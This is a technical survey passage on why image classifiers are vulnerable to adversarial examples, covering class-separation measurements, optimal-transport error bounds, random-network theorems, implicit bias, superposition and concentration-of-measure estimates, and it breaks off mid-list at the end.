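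That comparison favours the new classifier, since the attacker could use only changes that the classifier provably withstands. An unrestricted attack found changes that fooled it. Pal and colleagues fairly conclude that the two methods protect against different changes and can be combined. The guarantee on ordinary perturbation length is hard to compute for their method alone, and solving the optimisation problem took nearly 12 seconds per digit.

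Colour photographs don't lie near a few flat subspaces, so for CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues first passed the pictures through a network whose features match human judgements of similarity, and applied the method to those features. The results resembled those on digits, but the certificate covers only changes to the features. An attacker might still find a faint change to the picture that moves the features a long way, and Pal and colleagues leave this question open.

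### How far apart the classes are in real image sets

The separation condition is easier to check than localisation, at least for the pictures in a data set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured it in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a selection of ImageNet classes). For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference between corresponding values in the two pictures.

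| Image set | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker can make two pictures identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack size. All the distances in the table are larger than that, although SVHN's is only about 1.5 times the limit. Before measuring the distances, Yang and colleagues removed a handful of bad examples, including three photographs in Restricted ImageNet that appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog.

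If every two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every change smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to each class and chooses the nearest. A change smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Measuring these distances requires every member of each class, including pictures that nobody has taken yet.

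Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks could represent such a classifier. They trained standard networks on attacked pictures and, contrary to normal practice, included the test pictures in the training. The networks then classified at least 99.9% of the attacked test pictures correctly on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. When the researchers kept the test pictures out of the training, no method got above 53% on CIFAR-10, even though networks of this kind can represent a much more accurate classifier.

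Their measurements are also evidence against an argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In the example of Tsipras and co-workers, where an attacker hides thousands of faint signals, the two classes overlap, and the attacker must shift each faint signal by at least the distance between its averages in the two classes. The usual attacks on images are far smaller than the distances in the table.

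But measuring distance by the maximum change can overstate how well separated the classes are. Two nearly identical pictures from different classes count as far apart if a single value differs by 0.2. A robust classifier would then have to rely on that value to tell them apart, and the value may not indicate the class of new pictures.

Separation also doesn't make a class easy to recognise from examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other class and even farther from the known members of its own. A rule that copies the label of the nearest known picture would then mislabel it. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), robust accuracy usually rose with the distance between classes, but three altered versions of MNIST with the same distance gave robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

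### The lowest error that any classifier could reach

The smallest distance in a data set is not very informative if only a few pairs are close. It is more useful to know how many errors an attacker could force on the best possible classifier, which Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) worked out for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can turn both into the same picture, and the classifier can be right about only one of them. If we pair as many 3s as possible with 7s within 2ε of them, using each picture at most once, every pair forces at least one error. With 2,000 pictures in each class and 200 pairs, any classifier makes at least 200 errors on the 4,000 pictures, or 5%. A theorem about matchings shows that some classifier makes no more errors than this.

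Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, extends the argument to continuous distributions. Moving one input onto another costs nothing if the attacker can make them identical, and 1 otherwise. If the two classes are equally common and T is the lowest average cost of moving one onto the other, then

lowest possible robust error = (1 − T)/2.

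Unlike the theorems that start from a classifier's existing errors, this formula needs no assumption about how the data are spread, and it applies even if the classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs. If the classes are spread widely through a high-dimensional space, almost every input has a close partner in the other class, T falls towards zero, and the formula matches the pessimistic theorems. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit bounds of this sort from the geometry of the classes.

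Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for two classes at a time, using 2,000 training images per class, and compared it with the error of networks trained on adversarial images. The networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap widened as the perturbations grew. Training failed completely at a perturbation length of about 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes are better separated than the two MNIST classes, since an attacker needs a much larger perturbation to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

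The calculation is harder with more than two classes, because an attacker may be able to turn three or more pictures into the same one. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) give a method that lists every group of pictures that can be made identical, then finds the lowest possible error with a linear program. The full list is far too long for ten classes, but pairs are nearly enough. For CIFAR-10 and changes of length 3, they found 3 million confusable triples and 10 million groups of four, and including them didn't alter the bound.

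They then compared the bounds for the full training sets with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard.

| Image set | Length of the change | Lowest possible error on the training pictures | Error of the best certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The certified figures overstate the real errors, since they count every picture not proven robust as an error. But Dai and colleagues found a similar gap using an actual attack. On three classes of CIFAR-10, a network trained for robustness had an error of about 60% at a perturbation length where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

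Later work has mainly made such bounds faster to compute and more general. The algorithms in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also ignore the larger groups, and were tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory from counting errors to cross-entropy, the loss that most networks are trained to minimise, which also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. It gives tighter lower bounds for this loss and a formula for the best robust classifier.

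All these calculations share a weakness, because a few thousand points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, whether or not their classes overlap. One example is a set of 50,000 pictures of random noise, each with 3,072 values and a random label. No classifier could do better than guess on new pictures of this kind. Yet the closest two with different labels would be about 21 apart in length, and would differ by about 0.9 in at least one value, more than four times the figure for CIFAR-10. The lowest possible error on these 50,000 pictures would therefore be zero for every attack up to length 10.

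Yang and colleagues found that the separation between classes shrinks when they shuffle the labels, so pictures of the same class do lie closer together than pictures of different classes. They concede that measurements on a data set can't guarantee a robust classifier for all pictures. Pal and colleagues express the same reservation about the transport bounds and about their own similar calculation on CIFAR-10. But the measurements do rule out one explanation for the failures on these image sets, that pictures of different classes are too close together for any classifier to be robust.

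### The argument from human vision

Human vision offers evidence that doesn't depend on a finite sample. People classify photographs accurately, and a change too faint to notice doesn't make them see an ostrich instead of a bus. If a person counts as a classifier, a robust classifier of natural images exists. A theorem that rules one out for changes of that size must rest on a false assumption about natural images.

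Pal and colleagues use the argument this way, and infer that natural images are probably localised. They also argue against the theorems in which a few errors lie close to nearly every input. People sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6. If handwritten digits had strong concentration of measure, nearly every clear 5 would be close to a digit that people misread, which doesn't seem to be the case.

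Pal and colleagues, however, call human robustness imperfect and cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and co-workers made adversarial examples that fooled both computer vision models and people with limited time to look. If people need more time to resist such images, human vision is a weaker counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable than a classifier that never fails would be.

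Nobody has attacked a person's vision the way researchers attack networks. The strongest attacks compute how each pixel affects the network's scores, and no one can do that for a brain. Researchers can test whether changes that fool a network also fool people, but resisting this kind of attack is weak evidence of robustness, even for a network.

The argument is also partly circular, because people supply the labels. If the true class of an altered picture is whatever a careful observer calls it, careful observers can't be wrong about it. The argument therefore has to rest on people's answers staying the same under small changes, and researchers have tested that only for the changes they know how to make.

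### Whether anyone can find the robust classifier

Even if a robust classifier exists, a training method may not be able to find it. Pal and colleagues say that their theorem gives no general algorithm for finding one. The region that contains all pictures of cats may be so intricate that a network learns to label ordinary photographs correctly without learning to keep its decision boundary away from them.

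A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt and co-workers described a simple problem with two normally distributed classes in which learning a robust classifier takes more training examples than learning an accurate one, and the number needed for robustness grows with the dimension. Bhagoji and colleagues later calculated the lowest error that any learning method can reach on this problem with a given number of examples. Bubeck and co-workers constructed tasks in which no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn a robust classifier, although one exists. These results are compatible with the theorems of Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which put no limit on data or computing time.

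Higham cites a result directly about neural networks by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić. They showed that, for a fixed architecture, any training method will in some cases produce a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Their paper is subtitled "Why deep learning is unstable despite the existence of stable neural networks".

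## The case that the fault lies in how networks are built and trained

If robust classifiers exist, something keeps ordinary training from finding them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks behave too much like simple linear classifiers. The first suspicion had been nearly the opposite, that networks are too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers between the right ones. Designers like units such as the ReLU because their output follows a straight line over long stretches, which makes training easy. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when a network has many inputs.

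### Tiny changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most ε. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score moves by

ε · m · n.

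If a linear model's n weights have average magnitude m, changing every input value by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the increase is about 0.8 for a small image of a digit with 784 values and about 151 for a colour photograph with 150,528. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they move the score only about 1/√n as far.

The formula leaves out the size of the original score. The earlier classifier, which averages the bottom half of a picture, is also linear, but its weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, so extra pixels don't help an attacker. Linearity and high dimension together are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

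Extra pixels help the attacker if the weights are mostly unrelated to the patterns in the input, because the products then mostly cancel on ordinary inputs as well. If the input values have a size of about 1 and the weights have equal size and random signs, the ordinary score is about m · √n. The attacker can overcome it with an ε of about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the digit and 0.0026 for the photograph.

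Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks by treating them as if they were linear near the given input. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss responds to each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked digits. A neural network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

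They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their explanation, that networks behave too linearly, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, with a kink wherever two regions meet. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its attacked version would lie in the same region, but the path between them crossed more kinks than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. That is correct for exact linearity, but the network could still be nearly linear along the path, because the slope may hardly change even across many kinks.

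Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks could resist adversarial examples. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can keep its output constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples, but standard training doesn't require this. When they trained the MNIST network on attacked digits, its error under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of similar size left the error at 86% to 90%. Other researchers later found that multi-step attacks still defeated networks trained against this one-step attack.

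### Networks with random weights

Networks start training with random weights, and mathematicians can analyse them precisely in this state. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that in most such networks, a change of about 1/√n of the input's length, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to flip the answer for most inputs. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave a simpler proof for wider two-layer networks.

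Suppose the input has length √n, so that its values have a typical size of 1, and let the sign of the network's output decide between two classes. Three things are then true of nearly every random network:

- The output has a size of about 1, whatever the dimension, because it adds up many contributions with random signs that mostly cancel.
- In the steepest direction, the output changes by about 1 per unit of distance.
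- This slope stays nearly the same over any distance much shorter than √n.

The decision boundary is where the output is zero. If the output is about 1 and falls by about 1 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the boundary is about one unit away, and an attacker can reach it with a single step in that direction. The input has length √n, so the step is only about 3.6% of the input's length for a small digit and 0.26% for the large photograph.

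The slope changes little because a step of length 1 alters the signal reaching each hidden unit by about 1/√n of its usual size, where n is the number of input values. When n is 784, roughly 1% of the units switch on or off during the step. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, the path crosses about 100 kinks, yet the network still behaves almost linearly. Counting kinks, as the 2019 test did, can't rule out this weaker form of the linear explanation.

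The factor √n arises because two random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Here the weights are random, while the input can be anything. The network's steepest direction is nearly perpendicular to the input, so a boundary that is almost flat nearby passes close to the input. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, even one for which a robust classifier exists. The theorems about spheres and cubes can't cover such cases, because they apply to every classifier.

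Later proofs removed most of the restrictions on the network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. The bound on the length of the change is again proportional to 1/√n of the input's length, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows fast enough with n, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so there is no boundary nearby to cross. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width and allowed many kinds of unit besides the ReLU.

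Most image networks have been convolutional, which means they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covered these with a different argument. It considers all the versions of an input that can be made by rotating the list of numbers at every position in the same way. Random weights have no preferred direction, so a random network treats the original input like a random pick from these versions. If the network gives each answer on a fair share of them, then by concentration of measure nearly all of them are close to one with the opposite answer. This is the isoperimetric argument again, but it needs no assumption about how the data are spread.

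The dimension in Daniely's theorem is the number of values at each position, not the number of pixels. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, which is too few for a useful guarantee. The theorem might give a more useful guarantee for a network that first cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, since each patch could count as one position with 768 values. Daniely's proof also doesn't provide a method for finding the adversarial change.

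Most of these papers acknowledge that trained networks are not random. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled every digit to a length of 28, attacked 1,000 of them, and for most found an adversarial example a few units away. The estimate for random networks is about one unit, so training had not moved the boundary far from the digits.

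### What gradient descent prefers

Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Usually many settings of the weights would label every training example correctly, and gradient descent favours some over others. Researchers call this its implicit bias, and often credit it for the accuracy of networks on new inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the same bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

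They illustrate the problem with n training examples in n dimensions. Each example has √n in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, so all the examples are perpendicular to one another. Half belong to each class. They compare two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, that give exactly the same outputs on all the examples.

In the robust network, each unit's own example takes it well above its threshold, and all the other examples leave it well below. A change to the input shorter than √n/2 can affect only one unit, and can't change the network's answer.

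The fragile network has weights half as large and no thresholds, so every example sits exactly at the point where all the other units begin to activate. An attacker can slightly activate all the units of the opposite class at once, and together they outweigh the one correct unit. A change of length 2.8 is enough to do this in any dimension, while the robust network withstands changes of up to 14 in 784 dimensions and 194 in 150,528.

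Gradient descent may favour the fragile network because its weights are smaller. With the usual losses, training that continues long after every example is correct tends towards a solution that reaches the required outputs with small weights. In 784 dimensions, the squares of all the weights and thresholds add up to 785 in the fragile network and 1,572 in the robust one. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that reach the required outputs put the boundary as far as possible from the data, but small weights don't guarantee this in a network with hidden units.

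The general theorem covers networks with two layers of weights and any number of ReLU units, trained on N examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Training is idealised as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If neither class is rare, a change whose length is at most a constant times √(n/N) flips the answer on every training example, even though some network can withstand changes of length proportional to √n. The same change, with its sign reversed for one of the two classes, works on all the examples and against every network that training can produce. This matches observations that a single perturbation can fool a real network on many pictures and that attacks on one network often work on another.

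If the examples are random points, the theorem allows at most about √n of them, or 28 for a small image of a digit. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with up to n^1.5 examples, which is about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A single change much shorter than √n still flipped the classification of at least 92% of them. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and the experiments could not test robustness on new inputs.

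Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, answered that question for n-dimensional data in K clusters. Each cluster has a single label, and the cluster centres are all √n from the origin and nearly perpendicular to one another. Frei and colleagues proved that, even if the training set is much larger than n, gradient descent produces a network that labels new inputs correctly but can be fooled by a change whose length is proportional to √(n/K). A network with one unit per cluster would withstand changes of length √n/8.

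For example, with 100 very tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions and exactly perpendicular centres, the network with one unit per cluster withstands changes of length up to about 50. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network to a linear classifier that combines all the cluster directions into one. A change of length 10 is enough to fool that classifier.

The gap between the two lengths grows with the number of clusters, K. If K stays the same and the dimension n increases, both lengths grow with √n, so the attacker still has to change each value by the same amount. Extra dimensions reduce robustness only indirectly, by making room for more clusters that are nearly perpendicular. They do not make the data harder to classify robustly. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is robust.

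*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies the same failure, in which gradient descent averages the directions of a class's clusters instead of learning them separately. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs but almost always wrong after an attack of length proportional to √(n/K). When the labels identify each example's cluster, gradient descent learns the clusters separately, and the network is robust. The paper also compares the two kinds of label on CIFAR-10, training some networks with two broad classes and others with all ten.

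More detailed labels don't guarantee robustness, since *Feature Averaging* also proves that a fragile network can fit them perfectly. In practice, networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are still easy to fool, although each class may contain many clusters.

### Directions the data never use

The results about clusters concern changes that combine the clusters' directions, but an attacker can also use directions in which the data don't vary at all. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie entirely within a flat subspace of the input space, with ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

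Each gradient descent update to the first layer of such a network is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace. The components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keep their random starting values. They don't affect the output on ordinary inputs, but they do when an attacker adds a change that points out of the subspace. Melamed and colleagues proved that the length of the change needed to alter the network's answer is at most proportional to √(n/ℓ). The bound also depends on how confident the network is and how many of its units are active. Such a change doesn't bring the picture any closer to another class, so it gives no good reason for the answer to change.

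Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. If CIFAR-10 images had no variance in the other 2,856 directions, and half the hidden units were active for a given image, the network's output would have a slope of at least 0.48 in those directions, which is not much less than in a random network.

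But those directions hold the remaining 5% of the variance, so training does adjust the weights there to some extent. The theorem that guarantees an adversarial example also requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. The result about the slope has no such limit, but a steep slope doesn't prove that an adversarial example is nearby.

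Melamed and colleagues showed that designers can make a network more robust in the unused directions by starting training from smaller weights or by penalising large ones. Their experiments suggest that this may also work in deeper networks.

Their theorem seems to conflict with Higham's advice to reduce the intrinsic dimension of the data. If the number of pixels is fixed, lower-dimensional data leave more directions unused, which makes the network more vulnerable. The conflict disappears if the designer also removes the unused directions, for example by projecting every input onto the subspace that contains the data before the network processes it. Several experimental defences have tried something similar for data near a curved surface.

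### Networks of a fixed size

For Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, the mistake comes before training, when the designer fixes the number of layers and units. They construct classification problems in which, given enough random examples, three things hold with high probability:

- Some network of the chosen size labels all the training and validation examples correctly.
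- Every network of that size, however anyone trains it, gives a badly wrong output extremely close to some of those examples. The attacker needs to change at most two input values.
- Another network, whose size depends on the data, is correct on all the examples and on everything within a small distance of them.

The stable network is not of the chosen size, so no training method limited to networks of that size can find it. This includes adversarial training, and Bastounis and colleagues infer that if it made the network more stable, it would also make it less accurate. More data can make the problem worse, because the theorem guarantees more unstable examples as the data set grows.

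This result doesn't depend on high dimension, since it holds even for inputs with only two values. But the theorem has little bearing on practical image networks, because the number of examples it needs grows with the product of the widths of all the hidden layers, raised to the power 1.5. For three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it needs about 3 × 10¹³ examples, multiplied by an unspecified constant, to guarantee even one unstable example. The "stable" network is also only weakly stable, because the distance within which the theorem guarantees correct answers shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. Ten times as much data makes that distance 10,000 times smaller.

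A second theorem in the paper shows that allowing networks of other sizes might not be enough. For some standard training problems, a network that nearly minimises the loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability greater than one half.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

In the problems that Bastounis and colleagues constructed, an accurate network relies on a feature that predicts the class well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas and colleagues had argued that ordinary photographs contain many such features, which they called non-robust.

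Their main experiment began with ordinary CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture they chose a class at random, changed the picture slightly so that a standard network would assign it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the pictures in the new training set have the wrong label. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified 63% of them correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

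In a second version, they labeled every picture with the next class on the list, so all the dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. This consistently paired what a person sees in the training pictures with the wrong class. The new network still classified 44% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.

If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second couldn't have learned anything useful from them. They must therefore contain patterns that also help to predict the class of real pictures, even though people don't notice them. On this view, a network that uses these patterns is doing what its designers asked, since ordinary training rewards accuracy regardless of how easy a pattern is to alter. This view also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns.

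Montanari and Wu note that this account is compatible with the linear one. A network can respond almost linearly to many faint patterns, and an attacker can shift them all at once. The two accounts differ in where the patterns come from. According to Ilyas and co-workers, they are in the photographs, and a network that ignored them would lose useful information. In the theory of random weights, the directions an attacker uses need not predict anything.

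More recent work offers another explanation, based on how a network stores its features. Here a feature is a pattern the network recognises, such as fur or a wheel, not a single number in a list. A space with many dimensions has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can give each feature its own direction even when there are far more features than dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. The directions overlap slightly, so each feature disturbs the readings of the others. This normally does little harm, because only a few features appear in any one picture.

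An attacker can shift a network's reading of one pattern by slightly changing the strengths of many patterns at once. Suppose a network represents 10,000 patterns in 1,000 dimensions along random directions, with a typical overlap of about 0.03 between any two. Changing the strength of one pattern by 1 moves the network's reading of that pattern by 1. A change of the same length that alters all 10,000 strengths by 0.01 each, with suitable signs, moves the reading by about 2.5. As in Goodfellow's argument, tiny contributions add up, but here the attacker's advantage depends on the number of patterns per dimension, so extra dimensions inside the network would reduce it if the number of patterns stayed the same.

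Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would explain why the changes look like noise to people, since the attacker alters many patterns whose only connection to the target is that their directions overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in artificial settings where the researchers controlled its amount. The paper also finds that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which gives a second explanation for why attacks transfer. It presents superposition as adding to the explanations based on data and geometry, not replacing them.

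The evidence is strongest for small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability to changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension, and that this estimate fell under adversarial training. Its conclusions about deep networks are more cautious. Researchers compared the pattern of attacks with the overlaps in the network's final layer, but did not identify the features that the earlier layers had learned. A correlation between the attacks and the overlaps could also arise if the attacks exploit real similarities between classes. Superposition also has to account for the relabelling experiment, in which a network learned to recognise ordinary pictures from almost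 nothing but the attacker's changes.

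## Dispute one: how spread out are real images, and do more pixels mean more danger?

The high-dimensional theorems assume that data spread widely through the space, but critics say photographs don't. Since 2019, several groups have tested this on real image sets, and others have checked whether networks become easier to fool as images get more pixels.

### Looking for errors with few neighbours

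Suppose a classifier makes errors on a small share of the data. Those errors must lie close to nearly every input only if every region holding that share of the data is close to most of the rest. Finding a single region with little other data nearby would show that the errors can be far from many inputs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched for such regions in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

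A region with an intricate outline could wind between the available pictures and seem to have no neighbours, so they allowed only simple shapes. For attacks that limit the maximum change, the region was everything outside a set of boxes. They proved that the value given by the best such region converges to the true one as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together at suitable rates. Their program grouped training pictures from the densest parts of the data into clusters, put a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted how many test pictures fell in the region and how many an attacker could move into it. Because the program hadn't used the test pictures to choose the region, the result avoids the weakness of the optimal-transport bounds, which are calculated as if a few thousand points were the whole distribution.

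On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% were either in it or could be moved into it by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Concentration therefore doesn't stop a classifier with an ordinary error of 5.9% from having a robust error as low as 18.1%. The leading robust network at the time had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53%. For a fairer comparison, a region containing about 12.7% of the images gave a robust error of 29%. On MNIST, with a maximum change of 0.3, the best network's robust error of 10.7% seemed close to the limit of 8.3%.

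Even these limits were much too pessimistic. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single plane and counted everything on one side as errors. They tried planes at right angles to the directions in which the pictures vary most, and variants of these. To check the method, they generated normally distributed points in 784 dimensions, where they could calculate the right answer. For a region containing 5% of the points and a maximum change of one standard deviation, the true share within reach is 26%. The plane gave 26.4%, and the boxes gave 90%.

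On CIFAR-10, a plane cut off a region containing 5.2% of the pictures, and only 6.3% were within a change of 8/255 of that region. For MNIST, the estimate at 0.3 fell from 7.2% to 1.8%, so the MNIST network wasn't close to the limit. Photographs vary a great deal in overall brightness, so if a classifier got every very dark photograph wrong and the rest right, an attacker would have to darken almost all of an ordinary photograph to cause an error.

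Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure isn't an important reason why existing networks are vulnerable on these image sets. That seems right, but their figures don't show that photographs are less spread out than random noise. As the one-pixel classifier showed, concentration helps an attacker little when the limit is on how much any single value can change, even if the pictures are pure noise. For example, a classifier that is wrong whenever the first value is below 0.05 misclassifies 5% of such pictures, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can cause errors on only another 3.1%.

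Measuring perturbations by length distinguishes photographs from noise much better. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region containing 5.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and extending it by a length of 0.98 in every direction raises that share to only 6.6%. If the pictures were noise, the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use for the cube would raise it to at least 79%.

### Errors that a real classifier might make

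Perhaps no training method would produce a classifier that fails only on the darkest photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives a simple example with two normally distributed clusters, one for each class. The region with the fewest neighbours is at the far end of one cluster, where classification is easiest, but real classifiers make most of their errors near the border between the clusters.

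Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for regions that resemble the errors of real networks. They used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how different people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. A picture's uncertainty score is 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The pictures that the best robust networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average for the whole test set was below 0.1. Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in the region.

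For a classifier with an ordinary error of 8% and a maximum change of 8/255, they estimated the highest possible robust accuracy at about 82%. Without the labels, the plane method gave 90%. The best network at the time reached 66%, which is 34 percentage points short of perfect accuracy. Ordinary errors account for 8 of those points, concentration for 2 and ambiguous pictures for 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

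The 82% is not a firm ceiling. Zhang and Evans again used combinations of boxes, and a better search might find a region with fewer neighbours, as happened with the plane. They also took the threshold of 0.17 from existing networks, so the limit applies only to classifiers that struggle with the same ambiguous pictures.

All three studies use the error-region definition, under which a classifier can be robust even if two classes touch, provided its answer changes exactly where the true class changes. The studies therefore undermine the argument that a few errors must lie close to every input, but they don't show that the classes are far apart.

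### Adding pixels without adding detail

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a digit with 784 values into one with 3,136. They proved that when changes to an image are measured by their length, the limits on robustness grow exactly in proportion to b.

If a classifier of small digits withstands every change shorter than ε, we can use it to classify large digits by first averaging each b × b block of pixels. Averaging makes any change at least b times shorter, so an attacker needs a change of length at least bε. Conversely, a classifier of large digits can handle small ones if we enlarge them first, which makes every change b times longer. The length an attacker needs therefore grows with b while the number of pixels grows with b², so the change per pixel stays the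 same.

Networks trained in the ordinary way became far easier to fool as the digit images got larger. After adversarial training, the length of a successful attack doubled each time the images doubled in width, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10, where neighbouring pixels are less alike and the classes are probably more spread out. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, including how hard they are to learn.

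Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, also attribute the vulnerability to the classifier. They point out that classification should get easier as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels become more alike and image distributions become more peaked. But they proved that, in nearly all common network designs with random starting weights, the effect of a fixed small change to every input value grows with √n. The pattern persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised steep slopes more heavily.

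### The same photographs at several sizes

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, whereas real high-resolution photographs do. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started with large pictures and shrank them. They used three image sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
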